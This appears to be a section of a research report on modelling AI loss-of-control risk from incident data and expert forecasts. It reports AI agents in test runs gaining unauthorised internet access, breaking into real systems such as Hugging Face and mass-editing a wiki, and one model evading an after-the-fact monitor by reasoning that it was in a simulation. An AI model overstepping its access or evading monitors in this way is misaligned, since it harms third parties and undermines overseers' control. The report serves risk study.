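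Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 23,500. In four of them, Claude attacked the same organisation in the same exercise, so the six runs are closer to three independent events.

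In September, Anthropic (2026) added a seventh run, which the first search had missed, and widened the search to 481 million transcripts, but found no further cases as severe. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the first rate, although the agents' behaviour was the same. The wider search included many kinds of transcript from outside cybersecurity testing, and in some of these an agent presumably had little reason or opportunity to break into anything. A useful denominator would include only runs in which an escape was possible, and would separate solvable tasks from impossible ones.

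*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overstepping and deception. The catalogue is useful for studying how agents misbehave, but it can't give a rate without a measure of exposure. If the total rose to 60, agents might have become more dangerous, or there might be more agents or more people checking their logs.

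### How long detection and containment took

The next table gives the available intervals for seven incidents in 2026. Most of the dates come from the organisations running the agents, but those for the Australian case come from Bouke, and those for the German wiki come from SiliconANGLE, a technology news site.

| Incident | Onset | Detection | Onset to detection | Detection to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
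| OpenAI, intrusion into its own research systems | 26 June | 27 June | 1 day | 8 days |
| OpenAI, renewed internet access and the Hugging Face intrusion | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days | 1 day to the first measures, 10 days to the last model shutdown |
| AISI, cybersecurity challenge | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | About 1 hour |
| OpenAI, edits to a German wiki | 24 May | 21 June at the latest | 28 days at most | At least 1 day |
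| OpenAI, Australian statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | Not published |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | 23 July | 12 to 16 weeks | Run already over |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Run already over |

The wiki's detection date is an inference. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June and the editing stopped the next day, but OpenAI did not say when it learned of the problem (Fortune, 2026).

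The median delay before detection is about four weeks, but this is probably too short for incidents in general. The table contains only incidents found by September, so an escape in July that takes eight months to discover can't be in it yet. If half of all escapes took one month to find and half took ten, a search limited to the past six months would find only the quick ones and give an average of one month instead of five and a half. Statisticians can correct for this problem, called right truncation, by modelling each delay given that it was short enough to appear in the data, but seven incidents are too few for a reliable correction.

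"Detection" also covers several steps. The first unauthorised internet access was on 26 May, and one internal team noticed almost immediately, in late May, that agents were using the message board and the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to the first intrusion. Other staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the compromised system offline 40 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

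The same episode makes the recovery rate ambiguous. OpenAI took the system offline on 5 July and restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. A modeller could count two losses of control lasting 9 and 12 days, which gives a recovery rate of 2/21, or 9.5% a day. The modeller could also count one 24-day loss that includes the interruption, which gives 1/24, or 4.2% a day. To settle this, the modeller has to set a minimum length for a recovery before looking at the data.

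The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work and ended long before anybody noticed, so humans did nothing to regain control. Counting these endings as recoveries would greatly overstate how well people contained the agents. When estimating how long a loss of control would last for an agent with no scheduled end, analysts should treat the end of a test run as censoring, because nobody knows how long the loss of control would otherwise have lasted.

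Detection times may also be changing. OpenAI says that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but that a separate set, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. A risk simulation that draws escape and detection independently would leave out cases like this, where the cause of an escape also prevents its detection.

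Outside investigators have checked only part of these timelines. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's agents from 26 June to 13 July. The alert that led to the final containment came six days later. Bouke proposes that every incident report give the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. To estimate recovery, modellers would also need the date of containment.

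### Why agent rates are not rates for humanity

The operators of most of these agents had set them hacking tasks and switched off safeguards to measure what they could do, so rates estimated from these cases could be too high for ordinary use. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its products. Estimates could also be too low, because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. AISI couldn't rule this out after separate tests for sabotage of safety research.

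Models also change too quickly for one year's rate to apply to the next. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even a single model's rate is hard to estimate from one log. An Anthropic research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, apparently showing good judgement, but it usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same transcript. Such reruns are a promising way to estimate hazards because they produce many outcomes from the same situation, rather than the single outcome in the log.

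Developers decide much of what the public learns about agent incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki. OpenAI said it had not disclosed this because the incident resembled others it had already shared. That policy is reasonable for illustrating types of failure, but it makes counts useless for estimating frequency because it leaves out repeated failures. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to search training data for similar incidents and count them.

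Failures are also correlated. If ten agents each have a 9.15% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 62% if the escapes are independent, but Bouke's bounds range from 9% to 91%. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents used the shared channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion. A modeller who counted these as 700 independent escapes would expect far too many separate incidents and underestimate how large a single incident could be.

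Most importantly, an escape by one agent is not disempowerment. None of these incidents took away the public's ability to choose a government, command an army or decide who gets electricity. Barrett and colleagues point out that a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. In the gradual decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, agents might complete millions of authorised tasks while people lost influence, and Bouke's model would count every run as a success.

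The incidents may still be informative about larger risks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the event as a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last warning people get. Someone who doubted that agents would work around controls without being told to should now doubt it less, but the incidents don't provide a yearly probability of humans losing control.

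### What a linking model would need

A model connecting the two levels could start with the number of agent runs in a year, N, and the probability F that a run ends in escape. It would then need the probability u that an escape outlasts attempts to contain it, and the probability v that an uncontained escape costs the public its control over society. If escapes are independent, the yearly chance of losing control this way is

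1 − exp(−N × F × u × v)

As an invented example, if there are one billion runs a year, one run in 100,000 leads to an escape, and containment fails in one escape out of 100, there would be 100 uncontained escapes a year. The yearly chance of losing control would then be 0.01% if v, the chance that an uncontained escape leads to loss of control, is one in a million, and 9.5% if v is one in a thousand.

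Incident data can't distinguish between the two examples' values of u × v, one in 100 million and one in 100,000. None of the 20 incidents in which Bouke found an out-of-scope effect led to a loss of public control. Even if those incidents were a random and independent sample of all escapes, they would rule out only values above about 14%.

Containment times could help estimate u. Suppose an escaped agent needs 30 days to become too entrenched to remove, and that containment times follow an exponential distribution. If containment takes 10 days on average after the escape, 5% of escapes last 30 days. If it takes 20, 22% do. Doubling the average multiplies u by more than four. The few slowest cases therefore matter much more than the typical one, and truncated data are most likely to miss them.

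To estimate v, a modeller would have to know which agents work in the institutions that make each important decision, what those agents have permission to change, and whether people could carry on without them. An agent confined to a test server and one that runs a payment system might have the same escape hazard but very different values of v.

The model would also need to let incidents affect later rates. After the July incidents, OpenAI shut down a family of models and AISI began tightening its controls on internet access in response, so N, F and u all depend on what has already gone wrong. Because models and channels are shared, the model would need a term for simultaneous escapes, which could overwhelm the people responsible for containing them. It would also need a separate hazard for people losing influence without an escape. That hazard can't be estimated from agent logs, because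 the loss would come from governments and employers depending less on people.

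## Estimating society-wide change from indicators and dated forecasts

To estimate how fast people are losing influence over their governments and employers, researchers have to measure society repeatedly over many years or ask experts what they expect. So far, neither method has produced a rate that a modeller could use directly.

### Candidate indicators

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest using long-running studies to detect gradual disempowerment. Such studies would have few existing data series to build on.

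| Indicator | What exists | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consequential decisions delegated to AI | No general series. Generative AI assisted about 4% of US work hours in November 2024 | Use |
| How often humans override or reverse AI | Records for single industries. California began collecting them for self-driving test cars in 2014 | Influence, but only if someone also knows how often the AI is wrong |
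| Time needed to restore human operation | No public series. UK banks and insurers have had to set and test limits on disruption since 2022 | Ability to take back control |
| Labour's share of income | US figures from 1947 | How much the economy needs workers |
| Quality of democracy | Economist Intelligence Unit index since 2006 | The public's influence over government, whatever the threat to it |

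Hours of AI-assisted work measure use, which can differ greatly from influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models influence as the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. A driver who hears a recommended turn but takes the route she already had in mind is using the adviser without being influenced by it. A planning office could measure the difference by withholding AI advice in a random sample of cases. If AI assists with 60% of decisions, but only 5% of those would come out differently without it, the advice changes 3% of all decisions. This test fails once officials have forgotten how to decide unaided, because there is no independent judgement left to compare with.

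Override rates seem to measure human influence more directly. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture that counts human oversight as meaningful only if someone has the authority to overrule an algorithm and documented overrides exceed a set minimum. But a low override rate can mean either that the AI is usually right or that people are inattentive. Suppose officials overrule 3% of an AI system's recommendations. Oversight is working if those are the only wrong ones, but if 15% are wrong, the officials are catching at most a fifth of them. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by planting 100 recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the officials reject.

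Another part of the same index compares the diversity of AI-generated culture with that of human culture, and gives full marks if the AI-generated culture is at least as diverse. A society in which AI made every film and song could get full marks, so this part doesn't measure human influence.

Restoration time is probably the most useful of the five for a time-resolved model, because it bears directly on the recovery rate. It is also the hardest to collect, because organisations would have to switch off their AI systems, time how long people take to resume the work, and publish the result. The British tests cover disruption of every kind, and firms share the results with regulators rather than the public.

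Labour's share of income has the longest record. Kulveit and colleagues treat dependence on human workers as one reason that institutions serve people, so a steep fall in the share would be a warning. However, the US share began falling around 2000, long before companies could delegate work to chatbots. The measure could also miss a serious loss of human control. Judges and senior officials earn a tiny part of national income, so a country could hand all their decisions to AI without visibly changing labour's share.

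### What 1.5 million conversations measured

The largest direct measurement so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers mostly measured potential rather than actual distortion because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next.

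| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

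Some of the users with distorted beliefs had embraced conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

The ratings are less precise than the decimal places suggest. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

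Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used these because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within riskier topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then declined.

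The mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, though. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer mistakes to complain about, so personal conversations could make up a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that individuals are losing control at a rising rate. Satisfaction surveys wouldn't show whether they are, since users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favorably than average.

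Even a representative trend would leave out what a time-resolved model needs most, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and didn't follow people over time. Suppose 2% of users are heavily dependent on a chatbot in any month, and that this share is stable. It then equals

onset rate / (onset rate + recovery rate)

A monthly onset rate of 0.1% with a recovery rate of 4.9% produces the same steady 2% prevalence of dependence as an onset rate of 1% with a recovery rate of 49%. Dependence lasts about 20 months on average in the first case and two in the second. A modeller would learn more about recovery by following the same thousand people for a year than by collecting another million unconnected conversations.

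The study's definition concerns individuals, not the public's influence over society. It also counts losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values. For a model of human control, lost skills can matter long before anyone needs them. The researchers do connect individual disempowerment to society-wide change, suggesting that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and their output doesn't reflect the human members' values, more and more important work will drift away from what humans want.

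### Forecasts for more than one date

The first large set of dated forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated in teams and revised their answers. Since 2025, the institute has also regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026 for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

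| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

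Here, a "catastrophe" means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the tournament, "extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000 people.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, so the tournament's organisers rewarded long-range forecasters for predicting what other participants would say. The experts who did this best gave a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the figure for all experts, but there were only five of them. The method may reward good judgement, or just familiarity with other forecasters' views.

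AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports, different respondents saw different versions of the question:

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
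|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Inability to control AI is only one way that AI advances could cause such an outcome, so its probability should be no higher than that for AI advances in general, but the median answer was twice as high. Adding a 100-year limit barely changed the answers, which suggests either that respondents expected nearly all the risk to fall within a century or that they paid little attention to the date.

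In the same survey, researchers asked when AI would reach various milestones, and 196 people gave cumulative probabilities that fell over time. The researchers removed those answers as errors.

More recent panels have asked about other outcomes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 study in which 272 experts could revise their answers between rounds. They gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These probabilities can't be added together, because one event could count under several types. The underlying paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more useful for choosing what to measure. For most risks, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors.

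People who work on existential risk are much more worried than the LEAP panel. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 of them was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This is another estimate with a single date.

### Turning dated answers into hazards

If F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative probabilities at the start and end of an interval of n years, the yearly hazard during it is

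1 − [(1 − F₂) / (1 − F₁)]^(1/n)

For LEAP's rapid scenario between 2031 and 2050, this is 1 − (0.95 / 0.99)^(1/20), or 0.21%. In the next table, each date means the end of that year, and the first interval starts when the forecasters answered, which was 4.5 years before the end of 2030 for LEAP and 8.2 years before it for the tournament.

| Yearly hazard of an AI catastrophe | Until 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
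|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk about fivefold, which is right for the cumulative risk by 2050 and by 2100, but until 2030 the hazard is more than twelve times as high. In all four rows the hazard falls after 2050, as if the forecasters expected a period of danger followed by relative safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament in a similar way, to see whether forecasters expected new biological dangers to make the future riskier.

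But these shapes depend on small differences between round numbers. If LEAP's experts had said 0.5% instead of 1% for 2030 in the rapid scenario, the hazard would double after 2030 instead of staying level. If they had said 14% instead of 10% for 2100, the hazard wouldn't fall after 2050. The medians for different dates may also come from different people, so it would be better to convert each person's answers to hazards and then take the median.

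A yearly hazard is also the wrong form for a step risk, which comes with a single transition. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, therefore estimates some risks per event instead of per period. If most of the danger comes with the first superhuman AI system, experts should estimate when that system will arrive and how dangerous its arrival will be. Spreading the risk evenly over 20 years would overstate it in the years before the system arrives and understate it in the year of arrival.

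### Questions that would fill the gap

None of these forecasts can supply a recovery rate. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might leave the survivors in full control. AI Impacts asked only about permanent disempowerment, so a loss of control that lasted fifteen years wouldn't count. LEAP comes closest. Its experts see about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid, but they weren't asked how many might recover by 2050.

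A short questionnaire could cover both the loss and the recovery of human control. It would first define loss, for example as the public being able to reverse three or fewer of the ten consequential decisions used earlier to define human control. Recovery would count only if it lasted six months. The answers below are invented.

| Question | One expert's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the chance that humans lose control at least once by the end of 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2070? | 2%, 10%, 18%, 30% |
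| 2. If they lose control by 2070, what is the chance that they regain it within one year, within five years, and ever? | 40%, 70%, 80% |
| 3. If they regain it, what is the chance that they lose it again by the end of 2070? | 30% |
| 4. What is the chance that humans lack control at the end of 2070? | 9% |
| 5. What is the chance that a loss begins by the end of 2070 and is never reversed? | 3% |

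Software could check the answers while the expert is still there to fix them:

- the answers to questions 1 and 2 must not fall as the period gets longer;
- the answer to question 4 must lie between the answer to question 5 and the 2070 answer to question 1;
- the answer to question 5 must be at least the chance of a first loss multiplied by the chance that humans never recover from it.

This expert's answers fail the last check. A 30% chance of losing control, with a 20% chance of never regaining it, already gives 6%, twice the expert's direct answer of 3%. Later losses bring the total to about 7.9% if the same probabilities apply to each. The expert might decide that the chance of recovery is above 80%, that the chance of a loss is below 30%, or that 3% was too low.

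The modeller can also use the three recovery answers to test the simplest Markov chain's memoryless assumption, which is that the chance of recovery doesn't depend on how long a loss has lasted. With a constant 40% chance of recovery each year, 92% of losses would end within five years, but this expert estimates 70%. The expert's answers imply that half of the losses that last beyond the first year end in the next four, or about 16% a year. The modeller should therefore use separate states for recent and long-standing losses.

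### Whether experts can answer them

Past forecasts give good reason to doubt that anyone can estimate these rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers when it was published. On those questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. They also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so modellers can't yet use it to choose whose long-term figures to use.

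The wording of a question can affect a forecast even more than the forecaster's knowledge. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, panellists predicted how other panellists would answer a question, but the report originally presented the result as a probability of the event itself. The institute revised the report after readers noticed the problem. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) also warns that yes-or-no questions can hide how far a disaster might escalate, and that a low forecast can encourage people to act as though there were no risk.

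The usual reply is that a static estimate implies the same rates. Someone who gives a 5% chance of permanent loss of control by 2070 and a 30% chance of any loss of control has implied that one loss in six is permanent. Some of LEAP's forecasters reason about paths this way, giving lower probabilities because they expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

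That reply correctly shows that the assumptions exist, but not that stating them makes experts more accurate. People may judge a total better than its parts, as Soares argued about Carlsmith's premises. It makes sense to ask experts for both and run the model over the whole range of answers. If faster recovery looks worthwhile only at one end of that range, the survey results aren't enough to decide whether to pay for it.

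### How far other AI risk models have been tested

Quantitative modelling is more advanced for cyberattacks, where there are past losses to study. Nine probabilistic models of AI-assisted attacks divide each attack into steps and estimate how many attackers there are, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. For one scenario, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these figures would change if attackers had AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The experts answered twice, with a discussion in between. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so language models estimated the figures for the other scenarios. For the ransom scenario, the language models gave similar probabilities to the experts but lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers.

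That comparison checks one set of estimates against another. The developers had not yet compared any of the nine models with real incidents, and they assumed that defences stay the same as AI improves. They plan to apply the method to loss of control, which has no comparable record of past losses.

Untested models can still be useful. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents, and in 1979 it partly rejected the findings. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as the main source of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events.

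### Scoring forecasts of a trajectory

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away and recording how well each type of forecaster does. It acknowledges that extending these track records to distant questions is an unsolved problem. Forecasts of human control are also hard to test because humanity has only one trajectory. Forecasters could build a track record on hospitals, courts and government agencies, since there are thousands of them and some will lose and regain the ability to work without AI within a few years.

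Suppose 200 agencies hold a yearly drill in which staff must run an essential service without AI. This year 180 pass and 20 fail. Two forecasters both expect 20 failures next year:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agency that passed will fail | 5% | 10% | 10 of 180 fail |
| Chance that an agency that failed will pass | 45% | 90% | 9 of 20 pass |
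| Expected failures next year | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Average squared error per agency | 0.072 | 0.094 | |

The last row is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The forecasters would tie if scored only on the total number of failures, but scoring each transition shows that A predicted recovery much better. Drills like these would test estimates of how institutions lose and regain skills, but not whether a worldwide loss of control could be permanent.

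Forecasters could also predict the path of an existing series. LEAP's experts did this for the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The simplest rival forecast assumes the same growth rate:

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
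| Growth continues at the 2022–2025 rate | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

By 2031 the trend is well above both of the experts' forecasts, so the actual result will show whether their judgement improved on the trend. Someone will first have to decide which scenario came true, because each forecast applies to only one scenario.

LEAP has also begun repeating questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the first repeated question, on AI's effect on society by 2040, which panellists first answered in the summer of 2025. Repeated answers form a series of snapshots that shows how opinion responds to events, but a rise from one year to the next might mean either that the danger has grown or that experts have noticed a danger that was already there.

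Organisers also need to decide in advance what counts as the event. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.
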